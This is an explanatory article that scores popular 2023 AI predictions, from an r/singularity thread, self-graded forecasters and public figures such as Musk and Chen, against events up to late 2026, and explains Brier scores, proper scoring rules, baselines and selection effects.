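# Popular AI predictions of 2023 scored against what happened

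## The forecasts of 2023 and how a forecast is scored

In 2023 many people publicly predicted what artificial intelligence (AI) would do next, and often by when. They included forum posters, heads of AI companies, labour-market researchers, amateur and professional forecasters, and critics who had argued for years that the field oversold itself. Many of the predicted dates have now passed, so a reader in December 2026 can compare the predictions with what happened.

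Two products from the American company OpenAI prompted most of the forecasts. ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose, came out on 30 November 2022. OpenAI (2022) offered it as a free "research preview" and warned that it sometimes wrote plausible answers that were wrong. According to an account that the programmer Willison (2023) quoted on his blog, some employees ran a betting pool on how many people would use the tool in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president reported a million users within five days, ten times that guess.

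OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, as Guzman (2023) reported in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*. GPT-4 is a language model, the kind of program that underlies a chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-4* reported that it scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while the previous model, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. OpenAI acknowledged in the same announcement that GPT-4 still made up facts and made reasoning errors, so both enthusiasts and sceptics could cite it. The company also reported a forecast that came true. Its engineers had predicted GPT-4's final loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They used trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by extending a measured past rate of change. The method worked for a narrow technical quantity, and OpenAI added that some capabilities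 were still hard to predict.

Eight days after GPT-4 was released, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It has 31,810 signatures. The Decoder's *Musk, Wozniak, Bengio* reported that the signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the prize-winning AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of language models. Marcus's signature shows why it is a mistake to sort people into believers and doubters, since a person can worry about AI without expecting it to become brilliant soon. The letter is hardly a forecast, because it asks whether we should "automate away all the jobs" without giving a date by which that would be possible.

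Many people did give dates. When the researcher Jessica Taylor sees an AI prediction, she sets an email reminder for the day it falls due, and she published that year's collection as *2023 in AI predictions* (Taylor, 2023). The earliest prediction fell due in March 2024. The latest is from the economist Robin Hanson, whose estimate of when AI will surpass people at almost all tasks was "Centuries". The predictions in between include ones from pseudonymous forum users, the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, and Ted Sanders, who put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

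A forecast counts as one of 2023 if its author made it that year. Forecasts from late 2022 also count if they were about 2023 or were published in 2023. Each forecast needs its actual date, because someone writing in December 2022 had seen ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

### From a loose claim to one that can be scored

On 27 March 2023 the technology executive Siqi Chen, posting as siqichen (2023), wrote that he had heard GPT-5 would finish training that December and that OpenAI expected it to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly an AI that can do most mental work a person can, although people disagree about the definition. Chen predicted that "we will all hotly debate" whether GPT-5 qualifies, and concluded from this that it would qualify.

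Very little of this prediction can be checked. Outsiders cannot see when a training run ends, and Chen was reporting OpenAI's expectation secondhand. If a heated argument is enough to make a system AGI, nothing the system does could count against the prediction.

To make such a claim scorable, one has to settle who said it, what event would count, by what date, and who decides. The written conditions are called resolution criteria. A repaired version might be "OpenAI will release a model under the name GPT-5 by 31 December 2023, according to the company's own announcement." Anyone can score this version, but it is duller than what Chen wrote and slightly different in meaning, as repaired claims usually are.

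Some forecasters specify in advance how to test their predictions. In an entry on Taylor's list, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt gave a 50% probability that a typical language model of 2030 would beat the median mathematics professor at the University of California, San Diego, on five theorem statements chosen at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*. The model would have to solve a larger share of the problems than the median professor, and be faster on those it solved. These criteria are excellent, but the forecast could still go unresolved if nobody organises the test.

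According to the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2023), Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito found in January 2023 that GPT-3.5 answered about half of the bar exam's questions correctly, and wrote that GPT-4 might pass "within the next 0-18 months". GPT-4 passed in March, near the start of that range. Because they wrote "might", their forecast would not have been strictly wrong if it had failed. Katz and Bommarito also helped run the later test, with early access from OpenAI, so they were judging their own forecast. That matters less for an exam with a fixed pass mark than it would for a claim about something like creativity.

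The choice of criteria can decide the verdict. In 2016 the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do better than they do within five years. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a public scorecard from AI Forecast Ledger, turned this into a claim about employment, to be scored as met if AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021 and as failed if the workforce kept growing. It marked the forecast as missed because the number of US radiologists rose 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024, between 2014 and 2023. That growth is strong evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but it doesn't test his prediction about deep learning, since software could outperform radiologists at reading scans while hospitals kept hiring them. The employment figures also cover 2014 to 2023, while Hinton's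 forecast covered 2016 to 2021. The judges included two AI models, DeepSeek V4 and Grok, which checked the verdict separately and agreed, but their agreement doesn't make employment a valid measure of how well software reads scans.

### Verdicts, and errors in years

Most public claims come without a probability, and for these a label has to do. Five are enough:

| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
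| Right | The event happened as described and by the date given, or failed to happen where the forecaster had ruled it out |
| Partly right | The main direction was correct but a stated condition failed, such as the size or the company named |
| Wrong | The date passed without the event, or the event happened after the forecaster had ruled it out |
| Not yet due | The date lies ahead and events have not already settled the matter |
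| Cannot be scored | The claim lacks a date, or lacks conditions on which fair-minded judges could agree |

The score for a set of predictions can depend heavily on how much credit "partly right" earns. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field that ends with about ten predictions for the coming year, grades its own past predictions as hits, partials or misses. It gives half credit for a partial, but tells readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion". Its predictions of 2023 included five hits, two partials and three misses, which is 50% counting only hits and 60% with half credit. Its predictions of 2025 included two hits, five partials and three misses, so half credit more than doubles the score, from 20% to 45%.

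A label also doesn't show how early or late a forecast was. In 2023 the same publication predicted that within a year some group would spend over $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this as a miss in 2024 and now describes it as overtaken by events. It finds that its misses have more to do with timing than with direction. For claims of this kind, it helps to add the error in years, calculated as the date of the event minus the forecast date. A positive error means the forecaster expected the event too soon.

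OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-5, its most powerful AI yet* (Goldman, 2025). A forecast that it would arrive at the end of 2023 therefore has an error of +1.6 years. The error is negative when an event happens earlier than forecast. A commenter under Taylor's list had written down some AI developments at the end of 2022 and given them a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2024. He was "extremely surprised" that all of them had arrived by the end of 2023, at least one year early. If an event has still not happened, we know only a lower limit on the error, and that limit grows every day.

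A forecast that misses its deadline is false even if the error in years is small, but both the miss and its size are worth recording. In her later collection, *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged a forecast about the hardware needed to run a strong model "False, but close", because a suitable model came out one quarter late.

### Scoring a probability

A person who says "90%" has told us more than a person who says "probably", and a score can use the extra information. The standard one comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would learn to play whatever scoring system their employers used, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that left them nothing to gain by it. In its modern form it is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the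 forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event $i$, $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $N$ is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect and 1 the worst possible. Brier's original version added the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice as large as modern ones and run from 0 to 2.

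Suppose that somebody in January 2023 gave a 90% chance to GPT-4 appearing that year, and also 90% to GPT-5.

| Event in 2023 | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap | Squared gap for "50%" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 released | 0.90 | 1 | (0.90 − 1)² = 0.01 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 released | 0.90 | 0 | (0.90 − 0)² = 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Average | | | 0.41 | 0.25 |

One forecast was excellent and the other poor, and their average score is worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% to everything. This happens because errors are squared, so a miss at 90% scores 0.81, which is 81 times the 0.01 scored by a hit. A forecaster who says 90% each time needs three hits for every miss to get below 0.25 (the average is then 0.21). If those forecasts come true nine times in ten, the average is 0.09.

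The squaring may look arbitrary, but a plain gap would reward exaggeration. Take a forecaster who privately believes that an event has a 70% chance. If the penalty were simply the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, stating 70% would cost 0.42 on average and stating 100% would cost only 0.30, so the sensible move would be to bluff. With the squared gap, a forecaster who believes $q$ and states $p$ expects to score

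$$q(p-1)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term does not depend on the forecast. The term before it is smallest, at zero, when $p$ equals $q$, so forecasters can expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call any score with this property "proper", and "strictly proper" if no other forecast does as well as the honest one.

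The log score is strictly proper too. It depends only on the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and its penalty for overconfidence has no limit. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains that putting 0% on the true outcome scores minus infinity, which no later success can offset. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A narrow win on one score is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is better.

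For a date or a quantity, such as the year of GPT-5's release, a single yes-or-no probability is not enough. The forecaster gives a whole spread of probability over possible dates, and the usual measure is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \big(F(x) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le x\}\big)^2\,dx$$

$F(x)$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the event happening by date $x$, and the other term is 1 from the true date $y$ onwards and 0 before it. The formula in effect takes the Brier score for "will it have happened by this date?" on every date and adds up the results. A forecaster who put all the probability for GPT-5 on the end of 2023 gets a penalty of 1.6, the absolute error in years. A forecaster who put half on the end of 2023 and half on the end of 2025 has $F = 0.5$ throughout those two years. The squared gap is then 0.25 both before and after the release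 in August 2025, which gives a penalty of 0.5 over the two years, less than a third of the first forecaster's. Putting all the probability on the end of 2025 would have done slightly better, at 0.4.

Calibration is a separate measure of how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About 70% of the things a well-calibrated person calls 70% likely come true. Checking this takes many forecasts, so three predictions are too few to show whether a public figure is well or badly calibrated. A calibrated forecaster can still be useless. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Brier made the same point, that forecasts near 0 or 1 are the most useful, provided that the forecaster's skill justifies them.

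### Good compared with what

A Brier score of 0.2 means little without knowing what a person with no special insight would have scored on the same questions. Two very low baselines are always saying 50%, which gives 0.25, and picking probabilities at random, which gives 0.33 on average. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that pools its users' stated probabilities without any trading, explained the second figure in a defence of its record on AI.

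In 1950, Brier used a better baseline, the climate, which is how often an event happens over the long run. A forecaster has to beat that baseline to claim skill. In Brier's worked example, it rained on three out of ten occasions. Forecasting a 30% chance every time would have scored 0.21 in modern terms, and forecasting a long-run rate of 20% every time would have scored 0.22.

For AI predictions, the equivalent of a climate baseline is to assume that nothing unusual will happen this year. The State of AI Report rejects the coin flip as a baseline for this reason. It mostly predicts specific events that are unlikely in any given year, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition or an AI model beating a particular benchmark (a fixed set of test problems). If one in ten such events happens, someone who says 10% every time scores 0.09 without knowing anything about AI. A forecaster who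 scores 0.2 on these questions does better than a coin flip but worse than always saying 10%. For the same reason, getting half of these bold predictions right is more impressive than it sounds. How much more depends on the base rate, which is partly guesswork for one-off events in a fast-moving field.

The difficulty of the questions matters just as much. A perfectly calibrated forecaster will average about 0.05 on questions that all have a true probability of 95%, but 0.25 on questions with a true probability of 50%, with the same skill. Metaculus used this argument about its crowd's score of 0.207 on AI questions, since even perfect calibration gives a worse score when the true probability is between 30% and 70%. The argument is sound but limited, because nobody can observe the true probability of a one-off event, so a poor forecaster can always claim that the questions were hard.

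The cleaner remedy is to compare people on identical questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* explains that its researchers ranked people and AI models by plain Brier scores while everyone answered the same set, but had to change the method once the sets only partly overlapped. The forecasts of 2023 often have almost no questions in common. If a forum user predicted video generators and an economist predicted unemployment, the difference between their scores would reflect the questions more than the people.

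### Which forecasts get collected

Even a well-chosen score can mislead if the forecasts it covers are unusual, a distortion called the selection effect. AI Forecast Ledger, which logs what it calls the "loudest public predictions about AI", shows this on a small scale. As of its 15 August 2026 issue, it had logged 12 predictions and settled five. One had come true, that an AI would earn a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were predictions by Hinton about radiologists, by Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, by Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code, and by Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

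The score of one correct prediction out of five mostly reflects the choice of widely repeated claims, rather than the quality of AI forecasting in general. Claims get repeated because they are startling, and startling claims with near dates tend to fail. The sample is also tiny. If the editors had judged Hinton's prediction by how well software reads scans and decided he was right, the score would have risen from 20% to 40%.

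Taylor acknowledges the same problem in her own lists. Most of the predictions about 2025 that she evaluated had overestimated AI, and she notes that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive things soon. Commenters had already objected to her 2023 list on these grounds, and one asked why it left out the many people who thought AGI was not coming soon. Taylor answered that long timelines seemed to her the default view, and that the people around her stated specific short ones more often. She added Hanson and another sceptic, and asked for more. This bias can arise unintentionally, because few people think to write down a forecast like "nothing dramatic will happen by 2027". Surveys have a similar problem. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that the people who answered one such survey leaned junior and expected powerful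 AI fairly soon.

A forecast can be settled before its deadline only if the event in question happens, which proves right anyone who said it would happen and wrong anyone who said it would not. The long-range forecasts of 2023 that were already settled by December 2026 therefore all favour the people who expected fast progress, and would do so even if the cautious forecasters turned out to be right about most of the rest. The fair way to score forecasts is to count all those due by a given date, whatever their outcome, and to list separately any that were settled early but are due later.

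## Predictions on an enthusiasts' forum

In November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a member of the Reddit forum r/singularity asked the others what they expected from 2023, and several dozen people replied. The forum is named after the technological singularity, a hypothetical point at which technology starts improving itself too fast for anyone to foresee the result. A University of Stuttgart server has a copy of the thread, *2023 predictions* (2022), which includes each comment's points (upvotes minus downvotes). The copy probably comes from *WebArena* (2023), a set of imitation websites for testing AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. *WebArena* loaded 127,390 Reddit posts into forum software with the same layout as the copy.

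A thread like this is good evidence of what keen followers of AI found plausible before they knew the outcome. Because members chose whether to post, it is poor evidence of what the forum's typical member expected, let alone the public. Points are at best a rough sign of popularity. A comment announcing AGI for 1 January 2023, apparently as a joke, earned 25 points. A comment listing eight predictions gets a single score, which doesn't show which ones voters liked. Another popular comment was later deleted by its poster, and only the replies remain.

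Hardly anyone in the r/singularity thread gave a probability. *Register your predictions for 2023* (2022), a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggested giving a percentage for each prediction and promised that a copy of the thread would be saved on 6 January. The r/singularity thread mixed forecasts with hopes. The person who started it, a nurse, hoped to exist one day as an uploaded mind, but kept saving for retirement and lived "as if it won't happen".

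### Thirteen claims from the thread

The claims below are specific enough, or nearly enough, to compare with events.

| Claim | Points | Deadline | Outcome | Verdict | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 comes out in the first quarter of 2023 | 30 | March 2023 | Released 14 March 2023 | Right | 0 |
| GPT-4 comes out only in the last quarter of 2024 | 1 | Late 2024 | Released 14 March 2023 | Wrong | About −1.7 |
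| GPT-5 comes out by the end of 2023 | 5 | End of 2023 | Released 7 August 2025 | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Image generators have hands "figured out" | 56 | End of 2023 | Much better, still unreliable | Partly right | No agreed date |
| One model handles text, sound and images, and users can talk to it | 3 | End of 2023 | Both halves happened, in different products | Partly right | About +0.4 |
| A scaled-up Gato shows that "scale is all we need" | 47 | End of 2023 | No such model that year | Wrong | No agreed date |
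| Robotaxis spread to new cities | 47 | End of 2023 | They did, though one operator then stopped | Right | 0 |
| AI follows instructions and acts in a virtual or real setting | 12 | End of 2023 | GPT-4 completed 14% of web tasks in a test | Partly right | +1 to +2 |
| An AI can solve every International Mathematical Olympiad problem | 2 | End of 2023 | First perfect score in July 2026 | Wrong | +2.6 |
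| A hundred Tesla robots work in Tesla's factories | 3 | End of 2023 | Small deployments later | Wrong | Over +1 |
| Headsets displace smartphones as the leading device | 4 | End of 2026 | Smartphones still lead | Wrong | Still growing |
| 2023 is like 2022 for the average person, and new AI stays in the laboratory | 24 | End of 2023 | ChatGPT was free to use throughout | Partly right | Does not apply |
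| Language models only parrot and cannot do mathematics | 3 | None given | Five of six Olympiad problems solved in 2025 | Wrong on mathematics | Does not apply |

Two of the thirteen claims were right, but that is not the forum's hit rate, because many other comments were too vague to score and a different selection of claims would give a different total. Claims in comments with more points did better. Of the five in comments with at least 24 points, two were right, two partly right and one wrong. Of the eight in comments with 12 points or fewer, none was right and six were wrong. The voters seem to have had some sense of what was realistic, although thirteen claims is a small sample and voters may simply have found the safest predictions easiest to agree with.

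The most popular comment, with 102 points, guessed that GPT-4 would be the biggest thing in AI in 2023. Expecting its release that year took little special insight. In *How Accurate Were Our 2023 AI Predictions?*, the investor Toews (2023) marked as correct his own prediction, made at the end of 2022, that GPT-4 would come within a couple of months. The commenter who also expected GPT-5 by December assumed that OpenAI would need less than a year after GPT-4, but it took almost 29 months. GPT-4 came about 33 months after GPT-3, and adding the same gap again would have given a date of December 2025 for GPT-5, four months after its actual release.

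Image generators were notoriously bad at drawing hands in 2022. A year later the best programs drew normal hands far more often, but they still sometimes added or left out fingers. "Figured out" is hard to score because it doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable. Another commenter predicted perfect hands by the middle of 2025, which is no easier to score.

The prediction of a single model that users could talk to was nearly right. By the end of 2023 people could hold a spoken conversation with ChatGPT, but separate programs turned their speech into text and the answers back into speech. *Rating my AI predictions* reports that Google's Gemini could take in sound directly by then, and counts one of its own forecasts as wrong for that reason. In May 2024 OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single model that could take in speech, produce an answer and speak it.

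In 2022 the Google laboratory DeepMind introduced Gato, a single network that could play video games, caption images and control a robot arm. One commenter expected a larger version to prove that AI needed only scale, meaning bigger models trained with more data and computing power. DeepMind released no such version in 2023. Even if it had, one good model could hardly have shown that AI needed nothing else.

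The same commenter expected robotaxis in new cities and said to watch Waymo, Google's sister company. Waymo began carrying members of the public in Los Angeles in October 2023. Its rival Cruise also opened in new cities, but halted its driverless cars that month after one dragged a pedestrian. The prediction was right, but it would not have helped anyone foresee Cruise's suspension.

The result for agents was more mixed. *WebArena* tested GPT-4 on 812 tasks on imitation shopping sites, forums and other websites. GPT-4 completed 14.41% of them, compared with 78.24% for people. So in 2023 an AI could follow instructions and act on a computer, but it usually failed at these tasks.

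### The Olympiad claim

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students write full proofs for six very hard problems. One commenter predicted that in 2023 "an AI model will be good enough at math to solve all" six. The claim earned two points. It is one of the clearest in the thread because the contest has a marking scheme and official graders.

In 2024, two DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems then computed for two to three days (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). In July 2025, a version of Gemini read the problems in ordinary English and solved five of the six within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours. Willison (2025),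 in a blog post with the same title as Luong and Lockhart's, observed that OpenAI's model solved the same five.

A year later, at the 2026 contest, the model dots-note-3.0 from the Chinese company RedNote solved the full set of problems and scored 42 points out of 42, according to Chen (2026) in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei also announced a perfect result. The Ukrainian outlet InternetUA (2026) reported in *Наздогнав людей* that only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score.

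The commenter was therefore 2.6 years early. Much of that error comes from the word "all". If the commenter had predicted that an AI would solve most of the problems, the 2024 result would have met the prediction, and the error would have been about 0.6 years.

### Robots and headsets

Claims about physical products did worse. One commenter expected Tesla to have a hundred humanoid robots working in its factories by the end of 2023. Two years after that deadline, a robotics worker reviewing his own forecasts in *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* (2023) could cite only small deployments in car factories, by Tesla and the start-up Figure AI.

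Another commenter predicted that mixed-reality headsets, which overlay digital images on the wearer's view, would start to rival smartphones in 2025 and overtake them in 2026. Nothing close to this has happened, though a few weeks of 2026 remain. For 2023, the commenter gave a 50% chance that Apple's headset would be good enough to replace a phone, with battery life as the deciding factor, but Apple didn't start selling it until February 2024.

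The person who wrote this schedule also made three measured predictions for 2023 in the same list, all of which held up: "No AGI", more robotaxis, and no quantum computer fit to replace a laptop.

### The cautious posts

In the most popular cautious comment, with 24 points, a user predicted little change for the average person in 2023. The user thought there might be breakthroughs in the laboratory, but that ordinary people would not be able to use them. The prediction about access failed before 2023 began, when ChatGPT was released. By the end of 2023, hobbyists could also run language models at home, and Willison had one on his phone.

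The part about ordinary life held up better. ChatGPT's first million users were a remarkable number for a new product but a tiny share of the public. Enthusiasts could also overstate how quickly people were adopting it. AI Impacts (2023), a research group, refuted one widely repeated claim about ChatGPT's growth early that year. "Partly right" seems fair, though people who mark student essays for a living might well disagree.

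A cautious prediction could still score well on the forum. The 24-point comment also predicted "a ton" of change over the next two decades, which fitted the forum's outlook. A comment that predicted only another year of much the same ended on −4.

Another sceptic wrote that language models could not do mathematics or make analogies and could "only statistically parrot" their training data. A user replied that the sceptic must have paid no attention since 2014, and the reply earned one point more than the original. The remark about mathematics was a harsh but understandable description of the models available in November 2022. It was wrong as a forecast by July 2025 at the latest, when Gemini wrote rigorous proofs in ordinary language for problems it had been given that day.

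The sceptic also argued that scale alone was not the answer, and the Olympiad results do not refute this. Luong and Lockhart credit additional methods for the 2025 result, including new reinforcement learning techniques (training by reward) and a way of exploring several solutions at once. The comment never defined "parroting", so it is unclear whether the term still applies to a system that produces such proofs.

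*GPT-4 prediction*, a blog post from the months before GPT-4's release, expressed more careful doubts. Its full title ends "it won't be very useful". The blogger argued that standard tests gave too narrow a view of what language models could do, and that nobody could predict the order in which abilities would appear. GPT-3 had needed more scale to learn simple arithmetic than to become a skilled translator. But this unpredictability is as much a reason to expect pleasant surprises as disappointments, so the argument does not really support the title.

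### Individuals who graded themselves

A few private individuals left better records than the thread did. In March 2023 one forecaster published nine probabilities about language models, and nine months later graded them in *Rating my AI predictions*. Seven had resolved:

| Forecast for the end of 2023 | Probability | True? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or its successor can make images | 0.70 | Yes | 0.09 |
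| OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft announce no production-ready language model that handles video | 0.90 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Every public language model that accepts sound turns it into text first | 0.90 | No | 0.81 |
| Every public language model that accepts images takes in the image itself, not a caption | 0.70 | Yes | 0.09 |
| At least one public language model uses a quick look-up tool | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0025 |
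| ChatGPT or its successor uses such a tool | 0.70 | Yes | 0.09 |
| No public product is designed to make purchases for its user | 0.90 | Yes | 0.01 |
| Average (Brier score) | | | 0.1575 |

A score of 0.1575 is clearly better than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Almost three quarters of the penalty comes from the forecast about sound, and without it the average would be about 0.05. The forecaster blamed the wording of that forecast, which said "all" when they meant "most", so a single company attempting something technically feasible was enough to make it false. The forecaster also noticed they had been too cautious elsewhere, because every event they gave a 70% chance had happened.

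Seven forecasts are too few to establish skill, and they overlap, because if ChatGPT uses a look-up tool, then at least one public model does. The score also depends on the forecaster's own rulings. Google had shown Gemini apparently responding to video, but the forecaster did not count this because Google had confirmed that it made the film using still images and text prompts. If the forecaster had counted it, the Brier score would have been 0.27, worse than assigning a 50% probability to every forecast.

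The robotics worker wrote *My AI Predictions 2023 − 2026* in October 2023. He described the entries as guesses, each with a roughly 40% to 70% chance of coming true. Fifteen months later, he marked 13 as true or mostly true, six as false or mostly false, and three as debatable.

Of the 22 predictions, 59% came true, which is within his stated range, but eight of them looked only three months ahead, and he admitted that most of those were trivial. Seven of the 14 predictions for 2024 came true. Giving every prediction a probability of 55%, the middle of his range, would produce a Brier score of about 0.23 on the 19 that he could decide. Guessing 50% every time would score 0.25, and forecasts that stay close to 50% cannot score much better or worse than that.

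He had predicted "GPT-5 or equivalent" for 2024, and marked this mostly true because other models had by then improved on GPT-4 about as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5. Without "or equivalent", the prediction would have missed by seven months. In a second review a year later, he found that three of his failed predictions for 2024 had come true in 2025. He judged himself well calibrated on software and too optimistic about robots. His largest omission was reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and which, by his account, became the dominant approach within a year or so of his list.

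Letter grades leave even more room for generosity. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) first gave an A to the prediction that someone from the rationalist or effective altruist communities would commit a serious crime to hold back an AI company, citing a series of killings by a fringe group. The grade fell to D+ after commenters objected that the killings had nothing to do with stopping AI. The post still concludes that its predictions generally had progress coming faster than it did. One of the worst grades went to the prediction that by the end of 2022 an AI would regularly pass as human in a ten-minute conversation.

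### What the hits and the misses shared

The predictions that came true mostly concerned things that companies had already announced or were visibly close to finishing. People expected GPT-4 within months, and Waymo had named Los Angeles as its next city. One commenter in the thread, for example, listed four headsets as likely to appear in 2023. Meta and Sony had already announced theirs for that year, and both arrived on time. The other two, from Apple and Valve, were still rumours, and neither went on sale that year.

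Predictions based on announced plans could still be wrong. Another commenter was "certain" that the planned Aurora supercomputer would overtake Frontier as the world's fastest in 2023, but Frontier still led the ranking that November.

The optimistic predictions that failed usually needed several things to go right in a row. For GPT-5 to appear in 2023, OpenAI would have had to finish GPT-4 and then build its successor much faster than it had built GPT-4. Headsets had to become comfortable and cheap, and then hundreds of millions of people had to change a habit. Forecasts about "all" of something also failed easily, such as one commenter's that every Olympiad problem would be solved and another forecaster's that every model would transcribe sound first. Several of these optimists were right about the direction, and the software they described arrived one to three years late.

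The sceptics' misses had a different cause. They assumed that a 2022 limit on what AI could do, or on what the public could use, would last. The person who expected GPT-4 in late 2024 similarly assumed that OpenAI's past delays would continue.

Both groups missed the event that mattered most to the coming year. No one in the surviving comments predicted that within weeks a free chatbot, built on technology OpenAI already had, would make language models famous. Commenters did discuss GPT-4 at length, and some looked forward to AI companions or to talking with a model.

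## Dated claims and wagers by public figures

Few public figures go back to check the forecasts they staked their reputations on. Jessica Taylor's email reminders partly make up for this. Six entries in *2023 in AI predictions* fall due by the end of December 2026, not counting Max Tegmark's remark about a Metaculus date for weak AGI.

| Forecaster | Claim | Due | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the gears to ascension", a forum user | The hard part of AI alignment hits "like a train" as long-awaited breakthroughs arrive | March 2024 | Wrong |
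| John Pressman | 80% that most parties see alignment as solved or nearly so | October 2024 | Wrong |
| Jessica Taylor | AI may solve her word puzzle, but probably not similar ones that people find easy | July 2025 | Wrong |
| Elon Musk | AI can write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology | November 2026 | Partly right |
| Siqi Chen | You will be dead or have "a god as a servant" | November 2026 | Wrong |
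| Jai Bhavnani | Over 90% of smart contracts get exploited, through flaws that AI finds | December 2026 | Wrong, barring a disaster this month |

Musk's entry is the hardest to judge, and the verdict depends largely on whether his "or" means that one of the three feats is enough. If it does, he has a good case on technology. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and repeatedly improves programs, which had invented a better way to schedule jobs in Google's data centres. People had chosen the problem and written the test for success, so it is debatable how much of the inventing the AI did. New discoveries are less settled. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) gave only a "partial" to a forecast that AI agents would make a meaningful scientific discovery from start to finish, because three projects had reported discoveries but there was no broad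 agreement that they mattered. Musk did not specify who would judge the comparison with Rowling or how they would do it.

In the same remark, Musk said that AI might not yet be smarter than all humans by then. His later forecasts were bolder and have done worse. In 2024 he said AI would "probably" be smarter than any single human the next year. Taylor graded this "Mostly false" in *2025 in AI predictions*, adding that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate. In 2025 Musk expected superintelligence that year or "next year for sure".

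Chen's claim is more clearly wrong. His readers are alive, and although AI agents do a lot of useful work in December 2026, they still make mistakes that their users have to catch, so most people wouldn't call them gods.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and pays it out automatically, so a thief who finds a bug can sometimes empty it. Bhavnani was right that AI would become good at finding such bugs. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that AI agents could exploit about half of 405 contracts that thieves had already robbed. But when two models searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, they found only two new flaws. Newer models would surely find more, but Bhavnani's 90% was never likely, if only because a great many contracts hold nothing worth stealing.

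Pressman's forecast concerned alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their makers intend. He expected the arguments to move on to competition and misuse, and to some extent they did, but his main claim failed. In Taylor's collection for 2025, Gordon Worley still put about 70% on people failing to solve "steering" within five years, and David Krueger expected AI to cause human extinction. No poll of "most parties" exists, but it is hard to find a reading of the forecast on which Pressman was right. Because he gave it 80%, his squared gap is 0.64. The forum user who expected a crisis by March 2024 conceded under the list, "was wrong about when on that one", and guessed it would take another one to four years.

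### Taylor's own puzzle

Taylor asked for a sequence of 20 words, with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and exactly two where a word appears three times in a row. A patient person can do this with a pencil. Taylor thought a model might solve that exact puzzle by July 2025 but would probably fail on a similar one.

Readers immediately tried the task on ChatGPT. In one attempt, ChatGPT used letters instead of words, then gave 18 words, and reached 20 only after another reminder. In another attempt, it wrote a small computer program to do it. One commenter thought the remaining trouble was mostly due to training and prompting. He gave a 50% chance that by the end of 2024 Taylor would be unable, given an hour, to design a task of this kind that was easy for people and hard for the best AI agent. He counted a task as easy if at least 5% of college graduates could do it within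 five minutes.

Taylor replied that the best language model would probably not solve four of eight such problems by then. If it did, she said, she might think short-term progress was 1.6 times as fast as she would otherwise have thought. She kept seven of the eight problems private, which stopped anyone from training a model on them but also means outsiders can't check the result.

At the end of 2025 she graded her original forecast "False" and wrote that she had underestimated progress, "especially from reasoning models". She had hedged the forecast with "probably" and a question mark, so a more lenient judge might not have graded it false.

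### What the sceptics said AI could not do

To balance her list, Taylor looked for dated predictions by two well-known sceptics, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, that AGI would not arrive by some year, but a quick search found none. Sceptics more often say, without giving a date, that a type of system can't do something. Such a claim can be tested if it names the task, since one clear success refutes it, whereas no number of successes may be enough to refute a claim that the system doesn't *understand* the task.

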